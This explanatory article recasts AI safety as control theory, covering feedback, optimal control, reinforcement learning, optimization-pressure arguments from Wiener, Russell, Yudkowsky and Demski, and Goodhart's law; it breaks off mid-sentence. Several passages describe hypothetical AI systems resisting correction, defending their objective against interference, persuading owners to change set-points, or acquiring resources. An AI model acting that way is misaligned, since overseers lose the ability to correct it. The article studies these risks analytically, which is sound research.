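# Control theory and the risks of advanced AI: feedback, optimal control and optimization pressure

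## What is a control problem, and where does an AI system fit in it?

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time, towards a goal or away from danger. An early application was James Watt's governor of 1788, which held a steam engine to a steady speed. Later ones include autopilots, chemical plants and cruise control in cars. The central idea is feedback, which means measuring what the system does and using the measurement to choose the next action. AI systems now act on the world over long stretches, and their developers keep adjusting them, so some researchers have restated questions of AI safety as control problems. The AI does the steering in some of these problems and is steered by people in others.

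The word "control" also has two other uses in writing about AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "the control problem" to mean the problem of how the makers of an AI far more capable than any person could get the outcome they want from it, whether by limiting what it can do or by shaping what it aims at. A solution to this problem may or may not involve feedback. In the newest use, "control" refers to a programme of containing models that may be misaligned (may pursue goals their developers did not intend) with monitoring and restrictions meant to hold even if the models try to subvert them. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) distinguishes this use from formal control theory.

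### The parts of a control problem

A toilet cistern has nearly all the parts of a control problem, and *ECE 486 Control Systems*, a set of course notes from the University of Illinois, uses one as an example. The *plant* is the system under control, here the tank of water. The *controller* is whatever sets the inputs to the plant in order to steer it, here the arm that joins the float to the valve. The *input* is the flow through the valve. The *set-point* is the value at which the controller is meant to hold what it measures, here the water level at which the arm shuts the valve. A *disturbance* is an influence on the plant that the controller does not set, such as a flush or a slow leak.

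The *state* of a plant is the set of variables that summarize its past for the purpose of predicting its future (*System Modeling*, on FBSwiki, the companion site to Åström and Murray's textbook on feedback). *Fundamentals of Optimal Control* (Ji and Zuazua, 2026) gives a car's state as its position and velocity, and its inputs as the gas pedal and steering wheel. Anyone who knows the car's state and what the driver and the wind will do next can predict where it will go without knowing its past.

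A toaster on a timer works in *open loop*. It follows a plan fixed in advance, whatever happens to the bread. A driver who checks the speedometer and eases off the pedal works in *closed loop*, using a measurement to correct the action. Closing the loop changes how the whole system behaves, and engineers mainly want to know whether the resulting system is *stable*. An equilibrium is a state in which the system remains if nothing disturbs it. FBSwiki's *Dynamic Behavior* defines an equilibrium as stable if a system that starts near it stays near it, and as asymptotically stable if the system also converges to it. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back after a nudge. A broom balanced on the tip of its handle is also in equilibrium, but any nudge topples it unless a hand underneath keeps moving to catch it. The hand is a feedback controller that makes an unstable system stable. Feedback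 can also make a stable system unstable. If a shower takes five seconds to respond to the tap, a bather who turns the tap hard at each discomfort will make the water swing between scalding and freezing.

A plant is *observable* if its inputs and outputs, measured over some period, are enough to determine its state. A passenger who sees only the kilometre posts can read the car's position from them and time them to work out its speed. The speedometer alone is not enough to determine position, because two cars doing 90 km/h, one outside Lyon and one outside Lille, give identical readings however long the passenger watches. A plant is *controllable* if the available inputs can bring it to any desired state. Two identical rooms on a single radiator valve are not controllable, because the valve warms or cools both together and cannot hold one at 18 degrees and the other at 22. FBSwiki's *State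 Feedback* calls controllability "reachability", and some authors use "controllable" only for the weaker ability to bring a plant to the zero state.

According to Friedland's *Controllability and Observability*, R. E. Kalman introduced these two concepts in the 1950s to explain why an unstable machine can't be stabilized by adding a component that cancels the unstable part. Even when the cancellation is exact, the instability keeps growing inside the machine. It no longer appears in the relation between input and output, so the readings look normal until something breaks.

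### A heated room

Numbers make the value of feedback easier to see. The room that follows is an invention, and its figures come from no source. Each hour it loses a tenth of its temperature gap to the outside, so that

$$T' = T + u - 0.1\,(T - w),$$

where $T$ is the temperature now, $T'$ the temperature an hour later, $u$ the heating in degrees per hour and $w$ the temperature outside. The set-point is 20 degrees.

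In open loop, the heating stays fixed at 2 degrees an hour. When it is 0 degrees outside, a room at 20 degrees also loses 2 degrees an hour, so its temperature stays constant. If the temperature outside then falls to −10, the room starts losing 3 degrees an hour. It cools until it reaches 10 degrees, where the loss is back down to 2 degrees an hour.

A closed-loop controller keeps the 2 degrees an hour of heating and adds 0.4 degrees an hour for every degree the room is below 20. This time the room settles at 18. It is then 2 degrees short, so the heater delivers 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 degrees an hour, which is exactly what a room at 18 loses when it is −10 outside. The controller removes four-fifths of the effect of the cold snap by measuring only the indoor temperature, without a forecast or an outdoor thermometer.

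This kind of controller generally leaves a gap like the missing 2 degrees, because the extra heat comes only from error and would vanish if the error did. Engineers usually fix this with *integral* action, which adds heating in proportion to the error accumulated so far. FBSwiki's *Introduction* describes it as the mechanism that brings the steady error to zero. A cruder fix is to turn up the 0.4, which engineers call the gain. With gain $k$ the room settles $1/(k+0.1)$ degrees short, so a gain of 1.8 leaves it only about half a degree cold. But if the thermostat resets the heater just once an hour, any gain above 1.9 makes each correction throw the room further past its resting point than it was before. At a gain of 2, every swing is a tenth larger than the last, and the room gets alternately too hot and too cold until the heater reaches its limits. Pushing harder towards a set-point therefore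 helps at first but eventually makes the result much worse, even when the set-point is right.

### Optimal control and the Bellman equation

In the heated room a person picked the form of the controller and then the number 0.4. *Optimal control* hands that job to a calculation. The designer writes down a cost, and the controller is whatever rule makes the total cost smallest. The problem has these ingredients:

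- dynamics $x' = f(x, u, w)$, which give the next state $x'$ from the present state $x$, the input $u$ and the disturbance $w$;
- a cost $\ell(x, u)$ for each step and a cost $\Phi(x)$ for the final state, which the designer adds up over time;
- constraints, such as the most that the heater can deliver, or a temperature below which the pipes freeze.

The task is to find a rule $\pi$, called a policy, that chooses $u = \pi(x)$ so as to minimise the expected total

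$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_t, u_t) + \Phi(x_N)\Big]$$

while respecting the constraints. Costs and constraints do different work. A controller will accept more of one cost to save on another, whereas no saving pays for breaking a constraint. A constraint on the state also has to hold at every later step, which leads to the notion of a *safe set*, the states from which some course of action avoids failure for ever.

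Richard Bellman found the general method of solution in the 1950s. Let $V_t(x)$ be the *cost-to-go*, the smallest expected cost still to come from state $x$ at time $t$. The Bellman equation is

$$V_t(x) = \min_u \big\{\, \ell(x,u) + \mathbb{E}_w\big[V_{t+1}(f(x,u,w))\big] \big\}, \qquad V_N(x) = \Phi(x).$$

The least cost from the current state is the cost of the next step plus the least cost from the state it leads to, with the step chosen to minimize the sum. The equation averages over $w$ because the controller must act before it knows the disturbance. *Maximum Principles* (Recht, 2026) explains the reasoning with shortest paths. If the best route from A to B runs through Albuquerque, then the part from Albuquerque to B is also the best route between those two places. One can therefore start at the end and work backwards.

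The last hour in the invented room can show one step of this. Suppose the outside temperature is −10 degrees and the cost is the square of the heating plus the square of the final gap to 20 degrees. Calculus then gives the best heating as $10.5 - 0.45x$, where $x$ is the measured temperature. This is a feedback rule, even though the problem didn't specify feedback, and its gain of 0.45 is close to the hand-picked 0.4. From 20 degrees, the rule supplies 1.5 degrees of heating and lets the room fall to 18.5, because the cost function weights heating as heavily as discomfort. If the weight on heating is cut to a tenth, the optimal heating rises to about 2.7 degrees and the room ends at 19.7. The controller is optimal in both cases, but it behaves differently because someone chose a different cost function.

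When the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, as here, the best rule is always linear in the state and easy to compute. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, point out that the best rule also makes the system stable in the standard version of this case, where the target is zero and nothing disturbs the plant. At every step the cost-to-go falls by exactly the cost just incurred, so it never rises. It is also zero at the target and positive elsewhere, which makes it a *Lyapunov function*, the kind of quantity engineers use to prove that a system is stable.

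Recht calls solving the Bellman equation exactly "effectively not implementable" beyond linear systems and small discrete problems. On a grid, the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 values per variable, two variables need ten thousand cells and ten variables need $10^{20}$. Engineers therefore approximate. In model predictive control, for example, the controller plans a limited number of steps ahead from the measured state, applies the first input of the plan, and then measures and plans again. Vernade and colleagues write that the literature is full of designs that are optimal on paper but fragile in practice. This fragility is the reason for *robust control*, in which engineers design a controller for a whole range of plants around the model.

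### Reward in place of cost

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that developers use to train AI agents, addresses the same problem, usually without a known $f$. The system improves its policy by trying actions and receiving rewards. The survey *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) matches terms between the two fields: an agent is a controller, an environment is a system, and a reward is the opposite of a cost. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) prove that if the total is linear in the costs of the separate steps, a policy minimises the total cost if and only if it maximises the total reward obtained by changing the sign of each cost. This condition covers plain sums, discounted sums and long-run averages.

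The habits that come with reward can do more harm. Practitioners of reinforcement learning often multiply each later reward by a further power of a discount factor below 1, so that an endless sum stays finite. Georgiev and colleagues show with a toy example how this can change the task. Six positions in a row are numbered 0 to 5, and the goal is 5. Each step from a position $x$ before the goal costs $x + 1$, even if the step is to stay put, and there is no further cost after reaching the goal. Walking from 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever, so without discounting the walk is better. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying costs only 10 in total and walking costs about 11.4, so the optimal policy is to stay at 0. The optimization has worked correctly, but a term that someone added for mathematical convenience has become part of the objective.

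The two fields also differ in what they accept as success. Vernade and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as almost synonymous with the search for optimality, pursued largely in simulators where failure does no harm and judged by benchmark scores. Control engineers work on physical plants, put stability and safety first, and expect a proof. Much of the case for bringing control theory into AI safety depends on the hope that such proofs can be extended to systems built with reinforcement learning.

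### Three places for the AI system

Stating a control problem requires first choosing a plant and a controller. With an AI system, there are at least three ways to make that choice, and they raise different worries. The table applies each to an imaginary assistant that gives investment advice and can place trades.

| | AI as controller | AI as plant | AI and user as one loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | The user's savings and the market | The model itself | The model, the user and the savings together |
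| Who steers | The model | The developer's staff | The model, allowing for whatever the user may do |
| Inputs | Advice and trades | Training updates, instructions, shutdown | The model's messages and trades |
| Aim | The best total score on its objective | Measured behaviour close to a target | Never reaching ruin |

The first way to fit an AI system into a control problem is to treat the world as the plant and the AI's objective as the cost. This is the oldest version and the closest to the informal arguments about powerful optimizers. It lets us study what an ideally competent system would do without knowing how it works inside. People, including those trying to switch the system off, appear only as part of the plant or as disturbances. In Recht's example, a robot is sent for coffee and told not to run over the dog. The cost is high while there is no coffee, higher still if the dog dies,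 and zero once the robot has the coffee. Breaking a vase on the way to the kitchen adds nothing to the cost, because nobody thought to mention it. This approach assumes that a real AI system's behaviour comes close to solving some such problem, which is open to doubt. Recht thinks that a single optimization problem usually can't describe an interesting system.

The second casting turns the arrangement round. The AI is what changes, and people hold the set-point. Perrier gives a toy version in which the state is the list of the model's parameters, $\theta$, and the input is the update $u$ that the training process applies at each step:

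$$\theta' = \theta - u + \xi, \qquad y = c^{\top}\theta + v.$$

Here $\xi$ and $v$ are random noise, and $y$ is a single measured score, such as toxicity, which the developers want to keep near a target. Perrier argues that formulating alignment this way would allow guarantees that tests of particular models cannot give. The linear form is a simplification that makes the problem tractable, and real networks are far from linear. Even this simple model poses a serious difficulty, because the plant is controllable but not observable in the sense defined above. The updates can move every parameter, but the score depends on only one weighted combination of them. Two models with the same score may differ in every other respect, and repeated measurements of $y$ will not distinguish them.

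Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, develop the third casting. They object to judging an AI's outputs one at a time, because the harm often depends on what the user does next. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food, and the chatbot suggests taking a bowl. The suggestion is harmless in itself, but two steps later a metal bowl is in the microwave. They therefore define the state to include the world, the AI's internal representation of the interaction, and the person's beliefs and intentions, all of which can change with the actions of either party. The objective represents what people value, while a constraint represents what they need, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin. Safety means that the constraint holds at all times.

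This assignment of roles fits how people use chatbots, but it sets a demanding standard for safety. Since the AI cannot see the user's state of mind, Bajcsy and Fisac want safety to hold for any conceivable human behaviour, with an "appropriate" degree of pessimism about what is conceivable. Engineers who analyse aircraft collisions can bound the other pilot's behaviour by limits on thrust and angle of attack, but nobody has a comparable limit for what a person might do after reading advice. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that even in physical settings, rigid worst-case assumptions have often made machines too cautious to be much use.

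## What did earlier arguments mean by optimization pressure?

Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous rely on *optimization pressure*, which means how strongly a process pushes outcomes towards a high score on its objective. A typical argument is that a slightly wrong objective does little harm in a weak system, but a strong system will push the world towards whatever the objective actually rewards. Writers have made such arguments since at least 1960 without agreeing on what "strongly" means. Some meant how fast a machine acts, others how rare its results are or how many options it examines, and a system can rank high on one of these measures and low on another.

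### Purposes that nobody can correct in time

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave an early version of the argument in terms of feedback. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) disputed the view that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. His counterexample was a checkers program that compared the games it had won with those it had lost, and adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the features but not the final weights and so could not foresee how it would play.

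People control machines by feedback, and Wiener used two illnesses to show how this can fail. A paralysed person cannot move, while a person with locomotor ataxia has working muscles but cannot stand up because they get no signal about the position of their body. The owner of a machine with a working off switch can have the same problem as the ataxic patient if the machine acts faster than the owner can find out what it is doing. Wiener's example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner can stop the factory at any time, but by the time he learns that he should have done so six months earlier, the unsold bottles have bankrupted him.

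Wiener's best-known warning follows from this. If people cannot interfere effectively with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". People can live with a wrong purpose as long as their corrections arrive in time, much as a driver can live with a car that pulls slightly to the left. Without corrections, they have to get the purpose right before the machine starts. The danger in this version is that the machine acts faster than people can correct it, so it doesn't have to be cleverer than its owner.

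Wiener also saw that the purpose a machine ends up with could differ from the one its makers intended. A machine can't learn to fight a nuclear war from experience, so its makers would have to train it on a war game. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points with a strategy that destroys the country.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, thinks AI researchers have built their whole field around machines with fixed purposes. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he describes a "standard model" in which people define an objective and the machine pursues it. This model includes reinforcement learning with a given reward. It also includes control theory, where the objective is to minimise a cost function, and therefore the Bellman equation. Russell considers the model unworkable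 outside laboratories and board games, because people can seldom write down their objectives completely and correctly.

An engineer could reply that designers revise cost functions all the time. When the optimal heater lets the room get too cold, someone lowers the weight on heating. Russell's criticism is therefore strongest where a revision would come too late or the machine would prevent it, and he expects a sufficiently capable machine to defend its objective against interference. His present-day example is weaker. He argues that algorithms that select social media posts to maximise clicks learn to make their users more predictable, but he supports this with a magazine article he co-wrote.

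Russell proposes that the machine start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. He points out that the uncertainty would make no difference by itself, because if no more evidence is going to arrive, the machine can average over the possible objectives and treat the average as fixed. Uncertainty matters when information about people's preferences keeps arriving while the machine runs. In control terms, the standard model supplies the objective in open loop, and Russell's proposal closes the loop by using people's behaviour as feedback about the objective.

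### Counting the outcomes

Wiener and Russell explain why a wrong purpose is dangerous, but they offer no measure of how hard a machine pushes towards it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose blog posts shaped much of the later discussion of AI risk, proposed one. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, starts with a Toyota Corolla. It contains roughly $10^{29}$ atoms, and almost any other arrangement of them would not be a car. He treats an optimization process as something that hits small targets in large spaces of possibilities, and he counts it as more powerful the smaller the target. To measure this, one ranks the possible outcomes by the preferences of the process and computes

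$$\text{power in bits} = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}.$$

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes. A process that achieves the best one exerts $\log_2(1024/1) = 10$ bits of optimization power. One that achieves the second best exerts 9 bits, because two outcomes are at least that good. Each additional bit halves the fraction of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, so at 20 bits a random pick would do as well about one time in a million. If the outcomes are not equally likely, the calculation uses their probabilities instead of counts.

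The measure needs a preference ranking, and the economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that any behaviour optimizes *some* set of preferences. Yudkowsky answered that an observer should speak of preferences only when they help to predict something in advance. For example, someone playing against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. Attributing preferences to a coin that always lands heads does not help to predict how it will land.

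The choice of baseline is a harder problem. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, published the following month, Yudkowsky says that the measure depends on a prior description of how likely each outcome would be without optimization. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) includes this as a "default distribution", which may describe what happens if the agent does nothing or if it takes some default action. The baseline can change the score a good deal. For example, a thermostat that keeps a room within half a degree of 20 degrees scores 5.6 bits if the baseline makes every temperature from −10 to 40 degrees equally likely. It scores 3.3 bits if the baseline is a heater on a fixed setting and the weather makes every temperature from 15 to 25 degrees equally likely.

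Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected that a tiny target in a huge space can be trivial to hit. If the space slopes smoothly towards the best point, a simple program only has to follow the slope. A commenter on the second post gave the extreme example of writing ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours are the same. Only two strings qualify, so a program of a few lines scores 9,999,999 bits. Composing a pleasant song of the same length is much harder, but it scores lower because many more strings qualify.

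Yudkowsky replied that people should distinguish between how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence does. The alternating string looks easy to a programmer who has already thought of the short program, but blind trial and error would almost never find it. He proposed measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. This also addresses the complaint of another commenter, Tim Tyler, that exhaustive search usually ranks as the best algorithm if nobody counts the time it takes. Readers of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) were still arguing about whether the original measure already accounted for such resources.

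These replies are consistent, but they leave the measure less useful for arguments about pressure, because those arguments concern what happens when a system tries harder, and the number of bits describes only what it achieved. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* made the same distinction between *power*, which an observer can judge without knowing how a system works, and *effort*, which depends on the search method and how long it runs, and noted that people sometimes call effort "pressure".

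The number of bits is also a poor measure of how much damage a system does. Another commenter imagined an AI that exerts slightly less than one bit of optimization by Yudkowsky's measure. Its only goal is to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next flip. It vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures its energy) to power an endless check that the coin is gone.

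### Selection and control

Yudkowsky's measure is easiest to apply when someone can list the options in advance. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) argues that choosing among such options is only one of two activities that people call optimization. In *selection*, a process tries many options and keeps one. For example, simulated annealing is a search method that repeatedly changes a candidate solution and scores the result. Trying one candidate doesn't make another better or worse, and only the final choice counts. In *control*, a process follows a single path and acts along the way. A heat-seeking missile has only one flight, and each correction affects both the result and the corrections still available.

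In selection, the options are explicit, and a random choice among them is an obvious baseline. The alternatives to the missile's flight are hypothetical, and it isn't clear whether an "unoptimized" missile would fly straight, tumble or stay on its rack. The missile also need not contain any statement of its goal, so the observer may have to rank the possible flights as well as choose the baseline.

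A thermostat is a controller that does no searching. It only measures the temperature and corrects it. Demski suspects that a guided missile is similar, with a simple model of where its target is and a formula for steering, though he isn't sure how real missiles work. A chess program does both control and selection. Playing the game is control, because each move counts and can't be taken back, but the program chooses each move by examining many possible continuations, which is selection. Demski thinks putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build a very powerful controller.

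Selection can also produce a controller that does no selection itself. For example, someone used calculus to compare all the possible heating levels and find the optimal rule for the invented room, $10.5 - 0.45x$, but the heater that follows this rule only multiplies and subtracts. Similarly, training a neural network involves a long search over its parameters, and the finished network may or may not search when it runs.

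Mixing the two bothers Demski partly because a controller that searches does so inside a model, but controls things in the world. We can judge a chess program's search by how highly the program rates the move it finds, and the program itself by how many games it wins. These judgements usually agree in chess, where the program knows the rules exactly. They could differ widely for a system that trades in a real market, because more search finds plans that look better in the model, whether or not the model is right. An argument that a system steers the world powerfully because it searches a great deal is therefore incomplete without a reason to think that plans that look good in its model will also work in the world.

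The opposite mistake is to overlook controllers that don't search. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which prompted Demski's post, discusses how training could produce a model that is itself an optimizer. It counts a system as an optimizer only if the system searches internally for options that score well on an explicit objective. This definition excludes bottle caps, as intended, but it would also exclude an extremely complicated thermostat. Demski thinks such a system could be severely misaligned, though not as a result of planning to deceive anyone.

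Demski could not find an exact definition of the difference between selection and control. His best candidate was that in selection only the end result matters, whereas in control each result counts as it arrives. This definition correctly classifies the case of a gambler choosing between slot machines with fixed odds. All the machines remain available whatever the gambler does, which looks like selection, but every trial costs money, so Demski counts it as control. Evolution by natural selection is a counterexample, because he regards it as obviously a selection process, yet it produces results continuously and has no final output. He ended by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, and said that he was probably still somewhat confused.

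Several commenters objected. One argued that Demski had things backwards when he described control as what remains once search becomes impractical. If a hot tub is at 60°F and its owner wants 102°F, no pattern of switching the heater on and off will beat leaving it on until the water is hot enough. On this view, engineers search only when they don't know how their inputs affect the result. Demski replied that search works best when the model is good, as in chess. Both have a point, because the dynamics of the tub and of chess are equally well known, but only the tub has a simple best rule.

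A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* defended the narrower definition, suggesting that a system that searches will probably keep pursuing its objective in unfamiliar situations, where a plain controller may just stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this and agreed that a definition based on behaviour would be better, because behaviour is what causes harm. A reader of *Selection vs Control* with training in control systems doubted that internal structure reveals much about behaviour, since a robot built on one principle can imitate a robot built on the other. This reader found the distinction useful for imagining more kinds of AI system but not for ruling any out.

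### Systems that return to a target

In one of his replies to Legg, Yudkowsky described an optimization process as something that "squeezes the future into a particular region" from a range of starting conditions. A feedback controller does something similar, and the researcher Alex Flint makes this behaviour central to his definition in *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint calls a physical system an *optimizing system* if it tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so even if disturbed on the way.

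Flint's simplest example of an optimizing system is a program that finds the square root of 2 by minimising $(x^2-2)^2$. It starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce this expression. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it carries on from the new value and still reaches the answer. Builders at work on a house are another example, because if someone removes a wall at night, they will put it back the next day. The balls on a billiard table are not an optimizing system, because moving one slightly while they are in motion changes where they all end up.

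The size of the basin needs checking in each case. The code Flint prints doesn't work from every starting number, although he says the program can start from any number. A guess of −1 leads to $-\sqrt{2}$. With his step size, a guess above about 22 makes the program overshoot by more each time, so it never settles. The same thing happens to the heated room when an hourly thermostat's gain is too high.

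This is close to what control engineers call asymptotic stability, as in the marble that rolls back to the bottom of its bowl. Flint acknowledges the connection and describes an optimizing system as a dynamical system with one or more attractors. He allows a set of targets instead of a single equilibrium, but the set must be small compared with the basin. He also counts everything as part of the system, the builders as well as the house. Control theory is more exact about disturbances. A system recovers from a single push that leaves it inside its basin, but a persistent disturbance can hold it away from its target, as the cold snap held the room at 18 degrees.

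Flint proposes to describe optimizing systems by their *robustness*, meaning how many kinds of disturbance they can absorb and how large those disturbances can be. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimizing system, but a barrier will stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. Flint counts the system with the robot as a stronger case of optimization, even though the ball ends up in the same place. He also describes systems by how easily someone can give them a new target. The robot needs only a few changes to its memory, whereas without the robot, someone would have to reshape the valley by digging.

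The definition is broad enough to include uninteresting systems. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page that compares several definitions, notes that most of them count any movement towards an attractor, although people care about optimization because its results are surprising or impressive. A commenter on Flint's post pointed out that the comparison of sizes depends on how one describes the system, because adding variables that reset to zero at every step makes the basin as large as one likes and leaves the target the same size. The choice of configurations therefore affects the result, just as the choice of default distribution as a baseline affects Yudkowsky's measure. Another commenter observed that some goals have no target set. For example, if a vehicle is built to travel as fast as possible, no speed counts as fast enough.

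### Pressure in control terms

In an optimal control problem, at least four things can make a controller push harder towards its objective: a greater weight on error relative to effort, stronger actuators (the devices that act on the plant), a longer planning horizon, and a more extensive search for a good plan. These have different effects, although informal arguments tend to treat them as one quantity.

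An invented example shows how. A plant is 10 units away from its set-point, so its error is $x = 10$. The controller adds an input $u$, which makes the error $x + u$, and it chooses $u$ to minimise

$$q\,(x+u)^2 + r\,u^2,$$

where $q$ is the weight on error and $r$ the weight on effort. Setting the derivative to zero gives $u = -qx/(q+r)$. Suppose that the input also has a side effect of size $u^2$, such as pollution, which the designer left out of the cost. The table shows what happens in four cases. To work out the bits, it takes every final error between −10 and 10 as equally likely without a controller.

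| Case | Input | Final error | Optimization power | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q/r = 1$ | −5 | 5 | 1 bit | 25 |
| $q/r = 9$ | −9 | 1 | 3.3 bits | 81 |
| $q/r = 9$, input limited to 3 units | −3 | 7 | 0.5 bits | 9 |
| $q/r = 1$, nine steps in place of one | −1 at each step | 1 | 3.3 bits | 9 in total |

Raising the weight on error from 1 to 9 cuts the squared error from 25 to 1, but the side effect grows from 25 to 81. Someone who cared equally about the two would be worse off with the more accurate controller, since their sum rises from 50 to 82. This is what we would expect from the informal arguments. The side effect can't grow past 100 here, because even an infinite weight on error would only bring the input to −10. A goal with no set-point, like travelling as fast as possible, doesn't provide such a limit.

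The third case shows that a large weight achieves little with weak actuators. Critics of Yudkowsky's measure made a similar point with the example of a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous bank account and can then achieve far more than Einstein without becoming any cleverer.

In the last case, the controller plans over nine steps and is penalized for the sum of the squared inputs and the squared final error. It reaches the same final error as the controller with the heavy weight, and scores the same number of bits, but has a ninth of the side effect because the longer horizon allows smaller inputs. A longer horizon can also make a large penalty worth accepting. In the toy problem with six numbered positions, walking to the goal carries a penalty of 15 and staying put carries a penalty of 1 per step. Without discounting, a planner stays put if it looks 10 steps ahead but walks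 to the goal if it looks 20 steps ahead. Arguments that AI systems would gather resources for later use depend on long horizons in this way.

More search would not change the results in the table, because calculus gives the best input directly. Search matters in problems like chess, which have no such formula. Picking the best of 1,024 random plans gives about 10 bits of optimization, and doubling the number of plans adds about one more. These bits measure how high the plan is in the model's ranking, but how well it works in the world depends on how accurate the model is.

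The translation into control terms has three limitations. Yudkowsky wanted a scale for comparing evolution with a chess computer. A ratio of weights can't provide one, because it changes with the units of error and effort, so a ratio of 9 for a heater can't be compared with a ratio of 9 for a trading system. The translation also assumes that there is a cost function to put weights in, which may not be true of a trained network. Finally, it treats the controller as a fixed rule separate from the plant. But Flint's definition covers disturbances to the robot as well as to the ball, and an AI system that can edit its own code or sensors is part of the plant it controls.

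The most serious loss concerns the inputs, which a control problem specifies before anyone solves it. More weight, time or search can only lead the controller to use the same inputs differently. Yudkowsky's measure has no fixed list of inputs. His example is people who drill for geothermal energy to light their homes. They want the same thing as the candle-makers of earlier centuries, but they get it through parts of the world that the candle-makers didn't know about. Likewise, an AI system given a heater to run might discover that it can persuade the owner to change the set-point, an action that the equation for the room doesn't include.

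## Why can a nearly correct objective fail under strong optimization?

An optimal controller gives no weight to anything its cost function leaves out. In the invented example with weights $q$ and $r$, the omitted pollution grew only because larger inputs caused more of it. The damage can be worse when the omitted thing uses resources that would also serve the objective, because the controller then lowers its cost by taking those resources away.

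### When the objective leaves something out

In another invented example, a clinic has ten nurses, of whom $a$ see new patients and $b$ check on existing ones. The clinic's true value is $\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b}$, so each extra nurse in a job adds less than the one before. An AI scheduler tries only to make $a$ as large as possible. This is its *proxy objective*, a measurable goal that stands in for what its designers want.

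| Nurses for new patients (the proxy) | Nurses for old patients | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The scheduler moves one nurse at a time. The first three moves help, because the clinic had too few nurses for new patients. The next three undo the gain, and the last two leave the clinic much worse off than at the start. Someone who checked after three moves would have found the proxy and the true value rising together. *Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the real goal once someone optimizes it.

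Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that something similar happens under fairly general assumptions:

- The world has $L$ attributes that a person cares about, and the person's utility $U$ always rises with each of them.
- The attributes compete for resources. A state $s$ is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
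- The proxy depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes and always rises with each of those.
- A robot changes the world continuously and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go, or up without limit if nothing stops it.

If the world settles into a steady state under these assumptions, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

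The main theorem gives the condition under which a floor is harmful. For every level of utility $u$, the set of possible states with utility at least $u$ must be compact, roughly meaning that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. If this holds, only the floors limit the person's loss. For any $u$, however bad, a low enough floor on an omitted attribute guarantees that the person ends up with utility $u$ or less.

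The clinic can't assign fewer than zero nurses to a job, so its loss stops at 3.16. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are instead bank balances that can go negative but still add up to 10. If their true value is $-e^{-a}-e^{-b}$, lowering $b$ to −5 gives a value of about −148, and lowering it to −10 gives about −22,000. If the true value were simply $a+b$, shifting money between the accounts would do no harm, and the theorem's condition would fail.

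The theorem applies to any method of optimization, but it describes only where optimization ends. It doesn't show at what point the true value starts to fall, or how long a real system would take to reach that point. It also assumes a fixed objective that always rewards having more.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One forbids the robot from changing any attribute the proxy leaves out, so that a suitable proxy rises only when the true value does. In the clinic this would keep eight nurses on old patients, and since nobody is idle, the scheduler could do nothing. The rule is also hard to enforce, because the designers would have to protect attributes they failed to list.

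The other remedy is to let the person replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the robot off. This isn't enough by itself, because between two checks a robot could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to put the freed resources into the proxy. The person then builds each new proxy from the attributes for which another unit of resources adds the most value. Near the current state, any gain in such a proxy is a real gain. With two nurses on new patients and eight on old ones, another nurse adds about twice as much value with the new patients, so $a$ is the right proxy. At five each, the values are equal and the person should switch the robot off.

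The guarantee holds only if the robot moves slowly enough between checks, a mathematical version of Wiener's warning about fast machines. It also requires a person who can tell which attributes matter most at each check, and a robot that doesn't interfere when the person changes the proxy. If the person combines the two remedies, freezing most attributes and letting the robot trade only between those with the highest and lowest marginal value, the process converges to the best possible state.

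### When the objective contains errors

A proxy can cover everything its designers care about and still measure it inaccurately. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as

$$M = G + \xi,$$

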